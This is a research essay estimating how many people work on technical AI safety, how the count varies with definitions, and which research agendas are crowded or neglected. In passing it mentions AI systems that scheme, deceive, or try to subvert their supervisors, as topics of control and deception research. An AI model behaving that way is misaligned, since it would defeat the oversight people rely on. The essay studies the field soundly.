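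The 2025 count is also getting old. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May 2026, and a commenter extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 FTEs. Continued growth of 40% a year across the whole field, the rate implied by McAleese's totals of 400 and 1,100, would give a similar number. The estimate covers both policy and technical work, and if the split stayed the same, only about 770 FTEs would be technical. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably still too low because the 2025 figures had undercounted company staff and missed academics who do relevant work. The grantmaker also distrusted the growth model but had no newer estimate.

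### Safety staff at AI companies

The largest known gap is at the AI companies. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. When a reader said these numbers looked small, McAleese explained that he had tried to include teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, estimating their size partly from their published research. He conceded that many employees who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to the total.

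OpenAI's own figure is about 200 people, thirteen times McAleese's number. It comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board and testified in 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an update from The Verge's coverage of the trial, reports that he included the people who build guardrails and run evaluations, those who prepare for severe risks, the alignment team, the team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and several investigations groups. Both figures could be roughly right, since safety work includes tasks like blocking requests for malware, which may have nothing to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals.

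Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts her count at about 373 of the more than 11,000 people (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them are at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. McAleese's figure for those two is 70. Mentat warns that the total doesn't use a single definition, so it may combine a broad count at one company with a narrow one at another.

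The number of people working on AI safety at Google DeepMind depends heavily on who is included. In 2024 its safety researchers said that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible for the teams working on AGI alignment and on severe risks from its most capable models. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products or on robustness to hostile inputs. By 2026 the boundary was even harder to draw. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team once did much of the company's work on severe risks, but that the work now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". Part of their team used to avoid problems that were already priorities for Gemini, Google's main family of models, but now works with the Gemini developers to get alignment methods into the product. A Gemini engineer on such a project is doing alignment work, at least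 for a while, but would not appear on any list of safety teams.

OpenAI has changed its teams so often that a count based on their names can be too high or too low. Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety had left (*Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members had been moved to other jobs. Later that year, OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research while its head of safety was leaving (The Next Web, 2026). Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved groups' research. "Some" could mean most of it or very little, and head counts don't show which. A count based on names falls by seven when seven people leave a safety team, even if they all continue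 the same work, and stays the same if they stop doing safety work but keep "safety" in their job titles.

### Ratios of safety staff to AI developers

People often express neglectedness as the ratio of those who make AI more capable to those who make it safe. Published ratios range from tens to one up to about a thousand to one, mainly because definitions of an AI developer differ.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides the best recent count of AI developers. It estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. To separate people who build AI from those who only use it, Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs from the duties in job advertisements. They then calculated the share of advertisements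 in each occupation that were for such jobs, and applied that share to everyone employed in the occupation. The center's previous method, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million.

| People on the AI side | People on the safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 28 million US workers, by the centre's old definition | 604 technical FTEs worldwide (McAleese) | about 46,000 to 1 |
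| More than 100,000 capabilities researchers (Todd, 2022) | about 100 technical researchers (Todd, 2022) | at least 1,000 to 1 |
| 519,000 US AI developers (Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 604 technical FTEs worldwide (McAleese) | about 860 to 1 |
| Other staff at four leading companies, over 10,600 (Olson) | 373 safety staff at the same companies (Olson) | about 28 to 1 |

The first row is included only to show how much the answer depends on the definition. The third is more reasonable but still compares unlike groups. Data scientists and data engineers are the most common occupations among the 519,000, which includes people who train fraud detectors for banks as well as people who train the next Gemini. That figure also includes only people in the United States, while the 604 is a worldwide count. Todd's ratio looks similar, but in 2022 McAleese thought the number of capabilities researchers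 was far lower than 100,000, because he would count only those who advance the state of the art.

Olson's figures are closer to what most people have in mind, since they compare employees of the companies that build the most capable models. But the 10,600 others include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety staff at these companies must be below 28 to 1. If only half of the others build models, it is about 14 to 1. A narrower definition of safety would raise the ratio. If we used McAleese's count of 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead of Olson's 373, the ratio of all other staff to safety staff would be about 130 to 1.

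One of McAleese's readers thought the gap was widening, because staff numbers at AI companies suggested that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety. This may be true, but the 21% leaves out hiring at existing safety teams, so the two rates aren't comparable.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how many people alignment needs. Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared the field with climate change jobs, of which Britain alone has about 690,000, and with scientific projects. By one commenter's rough figures from ChatGPT, the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000, while the Apollo programme employed some 400,000 people and Newton worked out gravitation alone. That commenter concluded that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical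 problem. Another replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The genome and vaccine projects are optimistic comparisons, since both had a clear endpoint and methods that people already broadly understood.

### How far the count moves a newcomer's value

McAleese's count of 600 is a reasonable minimum for the number of people working on technical AI safety. Excluding the staff of training programmes would lower it, but new hires since September 2025 have probably more than made up the difference.

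A high estimate would replace his 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373, bringing the total to about 890. If he found only half of the relevant people elsewhere, the total rises to about 1,400. Another year or so of growth would take it to perhaps 1,700. *Safety Research & Resources*, a web page that compiles figures on the field, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including those in companies and universities. Many of them work on policy, so this evidence supports a technical count of at most about 3,000.

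The highest count is therefore five times the lowest, and with logarithmic returns, the value of adding one researcher differs by the same factor. If doubling the field would solve a tenth of the problem, the next person solves about 0.024% of it in a field of 600 and 0.005% in a field of 3,000. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, as Wagner-Döbler's finding about young fields might suggest, the value differs by a factor of only about 2.2.

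A factor of five equals more than eight years of growth at 21% a year, but it is small compared with the hundredfold ranges for solvability and personal fit.

The relevant end of the range depends on the job. For someone who would build guardrails for a chatbot, the count should include the hundreds of company employees who already do that work. For someone who would look for hidden goals in a model, it should exclude most of them. The choice can matter more within a single company than across the whole field. At OpenAI, the count is either 15 or 200 people, depending on who is included.

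## Counts of papers and the contribution of mainstream research

Head counts based on staff pages miss professors who study how language models fail but don't call their work "AI safety". Conference proceedings are a better place to find them, because they are public and list papers regardless of where the authors work. But the total can change several-fold depending on how someone decides which papers are about safety.

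### Deciding what a safety paper is

Keywords alone are a poor way to identify relevant papers. "Alignment" can mean giving an AI system the right goals or lining up two images, and "bias" can refer to a social harm or a statistical concept. Recent studies therefore have a person or a language model read at least the title and abstract of each candidate paper and check it against a written definition.

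Counts that define AI safety broadly include work that few alignment researchers would recognise as their own. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383, dropping any that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in a classifier's training data.

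Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition. It covers work on understanding very capable AI, giving it the right goals, keeping it under human control, and preventing misuse and catastrophe. General improvements in reliability don't count, so Silva classes attacks on large language models as safety research but attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research. Interpretability work counts if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if it studies a toy model, but Silva classes methods for explaining decisions to the people they affect as AI ethics.

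Silva also measured how much the definition of safety affects the count. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had already sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a broad definition that includes robustness and uncertainty. Of the 1,882 matched papers that they called safety, Silva classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where the overlap was 81%.

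### From 34 papers to 1,282

Silva's study is mainly about how safety research treats racial harm, but it also provides the best recent year-by-year data on the field's growth. It covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A language model classified every paper from its title and abstract, and a second pass removed papers for which safety was only a side note. That left 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the increase came after 2023, as the count rose from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

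The labels are imperfect. When Silva repeated the sorting with a different model, the two sets of labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to include them as being about safety or ethics. They matched less well on whether that concern was central to the paper, with a score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if a third of the 2025 labels were wrong, the number of papers would still have grown about 25-fold.

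The rules separating reliability papers from safety papers are a bigger worry. Under these rules, someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 moved from reliability to safety, even if their interests changed little. Attacks, defences, alignment training and risk testing together grew from 18% of safety papers to 60% over the period, so such moves may explain a fair part of the rise in safety papers.

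Still, safety papers at these conferences slightly more than doubled every year, while technical staff grew by perhaps 16 to 26% a year, by Stephen McAleese's counts. The gap is too large for a few productive people to explain. If an average paper takes half a researcher-year, the 2025 papers took about 640 researcher-years, more than all 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's count, and many of those people also work on things other than conference papers. The half-year is a guess, but almost any plausible figure would leave many authors outside his list.

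### Companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, searched them for a long list of keywords such as "safety", "privacy" or "evaluation", and had an OpenAI model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

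Many papers have authors from several places, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, gives OpenAI half a paper. Counted this way, the universities wrote 438 safety papers and the companies 255. That is about 12% of the universities' 3,578 papers on generative AI and 17% of the companies' 1,527. (An appendix to the study gives 3,140 and 1,272 as the totals, but those figures leave out the safety papers themselves.)

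| Study | Where it looked | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases, up to November 2023 | Any AI research with a safety motive and general use, including robustness to noisy data | 383 papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including benchmarking, bias and privacy | 12% of university papers, 17% of company papers |
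| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 0.5% of papers in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |

The 6.4% and 17% in the table measure different things, so they don't show that companies put nearly three times as much of their effort into safety as the research world at large. Silva's 6.4% is a share of all the papers the conferences accepted, including theory and computer vision, while the 17% is a share of generative AI papers alone. The 17% also includes ordinary performance tests and methods for making a chatbot more helpful, and it averages over five years in which the field changed fast. The comparison within the study by Strauss and colleagues is fairer because they apply the same rules to both groups, and there the companies' share is about 1.4 times as high.

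### China

Concordia AI, an organisation that tracks AI safety in China, counts papers on the safety of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month over the preceding six months, and 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia's July 2026 report found 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The number of key groups had reached 28, of which 20 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

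Monthly counts are noisy because authors rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, so the growth rate between those two months is not very reliable. The number of papers is more informative. McAleese lists only one Chinese group, and its 10 people don't write 57 papers a month, so his worldwide total probably leaves out many Chinese researchers, most of them in universities.

### What the counts leave out

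Paper counts are good evidence of how much attention safety gets, but much weaker evidence of how much useful work gets done. They show that mainstream researchers now write about safety far more than in 2020, and roughly where those researchers work.

Much alignment research never appears at a conference. Silva excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave out most preprints and the online forums where many alignment researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Paper counts therefore tend to omit the researchers whom head counts cover best.

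Companies also keep results to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If a company hired twenty more safety researchers but stopped publishing, these data would make it look as if it had stopped doing safety research.

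Quality is even harder to measure. Citations are the usual substitute, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But citation totals depend on a few famous papers. The dataset accidentally left out OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions from human feedback, which alone had 13,000 citations, compared with about 8,100 for all of Anthropic's papers on generative AI.

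A paper can also be labeled as safety research without addressing the hardest part of alignment. In Silva's data, 37% of safety abstracts don't describe any harm, and only 14 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about scheming and deception, in which a model hides what it is trying to do.

### Leech's case for academia

Even papers with no safety label may help with alignment. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that academics in neighbouring areas contribute about as much as dedicated safety researchers, or at least an amount of the same order of magnitude. He defined dedicated researchers as people at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, plus independents. About a third of their work took place at universities, and he credited it to them rather than to academia to avoid counting it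 twice.

His calculation starts with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimates what share of their work bears on the long-term problem of controlling very capable AI. Let $C$ be the share of AI work that makes systems more capable and $S$ the share that makes existing systems safer. Let $a$ be the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and $b$ the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. The relevant share is

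$$C\,a\,b + S\,b$$

Leech multiplies this by the number of academics, then cuts the result by 80%, assuming that work in a neighbouring area is worth only a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. He calls that discount very high and chose it for the sake of argument. He also leaves out industry, every other academic discipline, and the advantages universities have in senior staff, students and government money.

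Leech himself says that none of the four fractions is obvious. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 90,000 academics, $C$ is 80%, $S$ is 5%, $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.4% + 0.5% = 0.9%, or 810 people. After the 80% discount, they count as 162 dedicated researchers. A review of the dedicated field's output in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these made-up inputs academia contributes somewhat more than the dedicated field.

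As a rough check, Leech looked for academic work that turned out to matter for alignment. His examples include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and adversarial training, which later became part of a proposal for AI systems to debate each other with a human as judge. Stanford's Center for AI Safety was working on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

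Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, later adapted the method for 80,000 Hours. The adapted method gave a mean of 580 technical FTEs, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848, while a list of organisations gave a mean of 196. Including academics roughly tripled the estimated size of the field.

### Does work aimed elsewhere help?

Several people who replied to Leech agreed that academia was large and that some of its work overlapped with alignment, but thought his discount was too small. One commenter, Buck, argued that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with the core problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also pointed out that Leech's list had nine academic contributions from two decades. Leech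 had named two results from the dedicated field in the previous year or so that seemed more significant than any of those nine. Leech answered that he had just listed things he happened to know about.

The table shows the disagreement in numbers. It keeps the 810 people from the illustration, adds 100 dedicated researchers and varies only the discount. The last column assumes logarithmic returns and compares the value of one more dedicated researcher with what it would be if academics contributed nothing.

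| Discount on academic work | Academics' contribution, in dedicated researchers | Value of one more dedicated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 405 | 20% |
| 80% (Leech) | 162 | 38% |
| 95% | 41 | 71% |
| 98% | 16 | 86% |

Buck's 70% corresponds to a discount of about 95% here. Using Buck's discount instead of Leech's nearly doubles the estimated value of a newcomer, and nobody has measured the discount. The fraction $b$ matters just as much. Leech concedes that if short-term and long-term safety are two separate problems, both $b$ and academia's contribution are close to zero.

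Other causes get this kind of spillover too. Another commenter thought it would be odd to call animal welfare well staffed because so many academics study animals. Comparing causes by neglectedness therefore requires a similar correction for the other causes, and the ranking changes only if AI safety gets more outside help than they do. Leech didn't think his estimate would move AI safety down the list, since the field was still tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable. A reader who has already lowered a problem's solvability to allow for outside help, as 80,000 Hours does, would count that help twice by correcting for it again here.

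The debate dates from 2020, when Silva's conferences published 34 safety papers. One participant expected mainstream AI research to become less and less useful for alignment as it branched out, unless alignment became one of its main interests. To some extent that has happened. Safety is a stated main goal in most of the 1,282 papers from 2025, so Buck's objection to accidental help applies to them less. It still applies somewhat, because mentioning safety in an abstract takes no effort, and someone can try hard to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers without learning much about hidden goals.

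If there were still 90,000 academics in AI and they divided their time in the same proportions as the conference papers, about 5,700 of them would now be working on safety in Silva's sense. They would be equivalent to about 1,100 dedicated researchers at an 80% discount, or about 290 at 95%. Adding them to a dedicated field of 600 would cut the value of one more researcher to about a third of what the head count alone implies with the first discount, or about two thirds with the second. Both corrections are somewhat too large, because some of those papers come from companies and from people McAleese already counts.

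A single discount for all of academia is also a simplification. A newcomer who plans to look for new ways to make chatbots misbehave will be competing with hundreds of academic papers on that topic, and should hardly discount them. For someone working on the theory of how an agent far more capable than people would reason, even a 98% discount might be too small.

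## Which research agendas are crowded and which are nearly empty

Newcomers join a particular agenda, so they need to know how many people already work on it. The most detailed source is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. Arb, a research consultancy, sorted about 800 links to papers, posts and other work into more than 60 agendas and, for many agendas, guessed the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

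Arb's staff went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. They call the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each. They left out policy, misuse and security, and they admit they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about. An agenda nobody works on has no papers and won't appear in the review, which can at best show which agendas are nearly empty.

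| Agenda | What its researchers do | FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Nudge a model towards better behaviour, mostly with further training | over 500 | 43 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors that catch harmful requests and answers | 100 or more | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into separate concepts | 50–100 | 44 |
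| Control | Get useful work out of an AI that may be trying to subvert its supervisors | 5–50 | 22 |
| Scientist AI | Design AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act on goals of its own | 1–10 | 2 |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | Study the brain circuits behind social instincts, to adapt some of them for AI | 1–5 | 6 |
| Human inductive biases | Look for what human and machine learning have in common | 4 | 6 |

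Adding up the estimates gives too high a total. For 36 agendas, which exclude theory, evaluations and work on groups of interacting AIs, the low ends sum to about 1,200 FTEs, roughly twice the 600 or so that McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Much of the excess comes from the 500 people counted under iterative alignment, because most of them train commercial models and McAleese counted only dedicated safety teams. Without those 500, the low ends still sum to 710, probably because some people count towards several agendas. For example, Arb Research lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind under five.

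Fourteen of the 36 agendas are kinds of interpretability, and they account for more than half of the 710. Double counting is probably worst among these agendas, but halving their total would still leave interpretability one of the most crowded parts of the field.

Some agendas are small only because of how Arb divided the field. It split interpretability into fourteen agendas but gave a single estimate for nearly all the work on training models to behave better. One of the fourteen, human inductive biases, has only four people, but a newcomer there would have plenty of colleagues working on related questions. The small size of brainlike-AGI safety is harder to explain this way. Arb names only one researcher working on it, Steven Byrnes.

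Arb's ranges are also wide. Under the logarithmic model for several agendas, the next person would do as much good in reverse engineering as in Scientist AI only if reverse engineering were between 10 and 200 times as promising, depending on where the true numbers fall within those ranges.

Paper counts can make a well-staffed agenda look neglected. At least 100 people work on safeguards, but the agenda has only six listed outputs, because companies do most of the work and have little reason to publish it. Sparse coding has fewer people but 44 outputs.

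Gaps can also close within a year. Researchers discovered that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, can make it misbehave much more widely. Arb Research describes the study of this effect, called emergent misalignment, as a new agenda, but it already had 10 to 50 people working on it and 17 listed outputs.

### Where the next researchers are training

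Staff estimates describe people who already have jobs, while *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) covers what newcomers can train in. Garg collected the projects and mentors publicly listed by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth pursuing, so the lists together show where the field is betting.

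The number of projects on a theme doesn't show how many people work on it, though. SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One of them, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, has the labels "alignment", "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability". Because a project can have several labels, the shares of all the themes can add up to well over 100%. Another project, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, isn't alignment research.

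Fellowships probably also reinforce the existing distribution of researchers across agendas. Mentors tend to offer projects in areas they know, and an agenda with 150 researchers has many more potential mentors than one with four. A newcomer who needs supervision may therefore find it easiest to join an agenda where an extra person adds the least.

### What specialists would fund

For *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to say which areas deserved more money. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one of 105 areas.

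Respondents rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each research area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get the area's "promise", which has a maximum of 25.

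Unlike tractability in 80,000 Hours' framework, this tractability concerns a fixed amount of extra money. A careful respondent has therefore already accounted for how much work is being done, and multiplying promise by neglectedness would count the crowding twice.

Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second (20.22), followed by tests for deception and scheming (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Six of the top ten areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

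The order within the top five means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped below fifth place. Nine people rated monitoring of AI agents, so its score is more reliable.

The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written well-known papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. Many respondents were therefore judging their own line of work, while people who had considered an area and rejected it were less likely to rate it. This may partly explain why 52 of the 53 respondents scored at least one area 4 or more on both measures.

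Some of the favourites look neglected if you count only papers. The website version of Arb's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists six papers on testing models for capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, compared with 34 on capability tests in general. But companies report many such tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's system cards are about 60 pages long and contain much of its public safety work. Research on monitoring AI agents isn't empty either, since it overlaps with work on control and safeguards.

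Interpretability shows the sharpest contrast between respondents' ratings and where people work. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million, including mechanistic reasoning, which is close to reverse engineering, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding information that a model has but that doesn't appear in its answers. One explanation is that $10 million adds few people to a large agenda. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, it pays for 20 people for two years. That would increase the staff of reverse engineering by 10 to 20% but at least triple the staff of Scientist AI. Diminishing returns would produce low tractability scores for big agendas even if the work is going well.

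The rest of the eight were security engineering, such as protecting the keys to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, likewise ranks many of the most important security areas among the hardest to carry out. Irregular expects these areas to need large institutions or governments. One more researcher may not help much with such work, even if few people are doing it.

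### The case for trying neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy that had previously put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, set up an alignment team to pursue agendas that others ignore. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of a vast space of possible approaches, and that the field was too young to have settled on its basic methods. The dominant agendas might be local maxima, meaning that no small change would improve them but a very different approach would be much better. If so, spreading effort over many unusual ideas would be more likely to find that approach than adding people to the popular agendas.

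How well this works depends on how different the ideas are. Suppose a team tries ten long shots, each with a 1% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is almost 10%. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be barely more than 1%.

Five of AE Studio's ten examples draw on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces. They include copying the mechanisms behind human empathy, training AI on signals from people's brains, and using interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable. The company has expertise in these fields, which is a good reason for it to choose them, but the ideas are less diverse than you would expect from a list of ten. Four of the other five are ways to bring in people or money, such as lobbying governments to fund alignment research.

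The remaining example was provably safe AI, which is built so that developers can guarantee some of its behaviour. By the end of 2025, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 100 people were working on guaranteed-safe AI, and the funders included a British government agency. This interest from others may support AE Studio's judgement that the approach was worth trying, but it also means the approach is no longer a good example of a neglected one. AE Studio's own programme had 15 people and three listed outputs, which is too little evidence to tell whether searching for neglected ideas is better than joining an established agenda.

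### Why an agenda might be empty

An agenda can be empty because informed people considered it and decided against it. AE Studio concedes that many of its guesses may be ill-conceived, but it suggests that others might have overlooked the study of human empathy for reasons unrelated to its merit. Most alignment researchers trained in mathematics or computer science, so they may not follow cognitive science. They may also confuse learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will resemble a brain. Both explanations are plausible, but people could defend a bad idea in the same way, and AE Studio labels them speculation.

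One way to test such explanations is to look for written criticism. If several experts had tried an agenda and given up, some of them would probably have explained why. Arb Research lists critiques for most agendas, including at least eight for iterative alignment and four for guaranteed-safe AI. It describes critiques of Scientist AI as "hard to find" and lists none for AE Studio's programme. This suggests that experts have left these two agendas largely unexamined rather than rejected them. The evidence is weak, though, because people seldom explain in writing why they chose not to work on something, and popular agendas attract critics because they are popular.

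Scientist AI also has prominent support. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, leads it, and its funders include the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, so obscurity can't explain its small staff.

An agenda's size is only weak evidence that it is promising, because it can stay large after some of its best-informed researchers have left. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. It now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and checks its progress against experiments. Earlier that year, the team had also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, after disappointing results. By Arb's estimate, 50 to 100 people still worked on sparse coding. Some of them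 may have good reasons to disagree with the DeepMind team, but people also take time to change direction.

Slow results can also keep an agenda small. Respondents to the expert survey generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theory, but the survey asked about progress within two years, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts slower research at a disadvantage. Some theoretical agendas have very few people. Arb Research names just three researchers trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI. A low survey score is weak evidence of whether such work would produce useful results in ten years, although someone who expects very capable AI within five years might reasonably use the same two-year test.

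### Gaps that more than one source identifies

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch made an early attempt to rank research areas by neglect as well as usefulness. He rated computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, far above most other areas. He thought aligning each AI with its own user wouldn't by itself make society safer, and might even speed up destructive competition. In his view, AI systems would also need to fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair.

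The alignment researcher Paul Christiano would have ranked the areas differently. He thought that if developers can control what their AI is trying to do, it is less likely to do something nobody wants. He also thought existing institutions such as markets and governments could then use aligned AI to handle many of the remaining conflicts. A commenter, Sammy Martin, asked why people should rely entirely on that plan when the alternative was "relatively neglected". Christiano replied that he wasn't proposing that they should. He wanted to know why Critch considered the alternative so much more important even before accounting for neglect.

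They disagreed in the same way about robustness to unfamiliar inputs. Critch thought that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better robustness mostly leads them to release it sooner. Christiano expected companies to trade reliability against other qualities, so better robustness would also make the released system safer. Counting robustness researchers couldn't have settled this, because the two men disagreed about what the research would achieve.

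Work on groups of interacting AIs now has broader support. O'Brien and colleagues found that specialists consistently rated it highly, and recommend funding places to test such systems. Critch had reached a similar conclusion about its importance more than four years earlier, by a different method. The area is no longer empty. Arb Research lists separate agendas for theory and practical tools, with more than a dozen researchers and groups in total.

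Researchers more often agree broadly on which topics matter than on which are neglected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a conference to which more than 100 people from 11 countries contributed. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release, and it lists better methods for measuring risk as an important open area. But it doesn't include how many people were working on any of these topics, so a topic's place on the list is no evidence that it is neglected.

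Several people and groups think alignment research should learn from the human brain, including AE Studio, Byrnes and the few people studying human inductive biases. They aren't entirely independent, since Byrnes commented on a draft of AE Studio's plan. The case for using brain-computer interfaces to improve alignment researchers rests mainly on AE Studio's judgement, and the very high ranking of computational social choice rests on Critch's.

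## How much work aims to solve the whole problem

Hundreds of people can work on a research agenda that none of them expects to solve the whole problem. Someone who improves a chatbot's filters, for example, knows that filters won't settle whether people can trust a far more capable AI. People who complain that almost nobody works on the core of alignment usually mean that most research has limited aims like this.

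A comprehensive solution is a proposal intended to make highly capable AI safe without relying on another unsolved method. Incremental work aims only to improve one safety measure or the understanding of one failure. The distinction concerns only the work's aim, so a comprehensive proposal may have almost no chance of working, and incremental work may still prevent a disaster next year.

### Attempts at a whole solution

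One family of attempts, scalable oversight, looks for ways people can supervise AI whose work they couldn't check unaided. In a version called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone can still reward the honest side.

Some theorists want to back such a method with an asymptotic guarantee. Let $p(n)$ be the chance that a system behaves unsafely after training on an amount $n$ of data and computing time, and let $\varepsilon$ be a chance low enough to tolerate. The guarantee is then

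$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} p(n) \le \varepsilon$$

The formula means that with enough training, the risk settles at or below the tolerable level. It doesn't specify how much training is enough, which could be more than anyone can afford. Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 to do this kind of research, points out that such guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

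Even debate needs other research on how networks learn. Its theory describes an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy. Even if honest argument wins at that equilibrium, the theory would not help if ordinary training never reached it.

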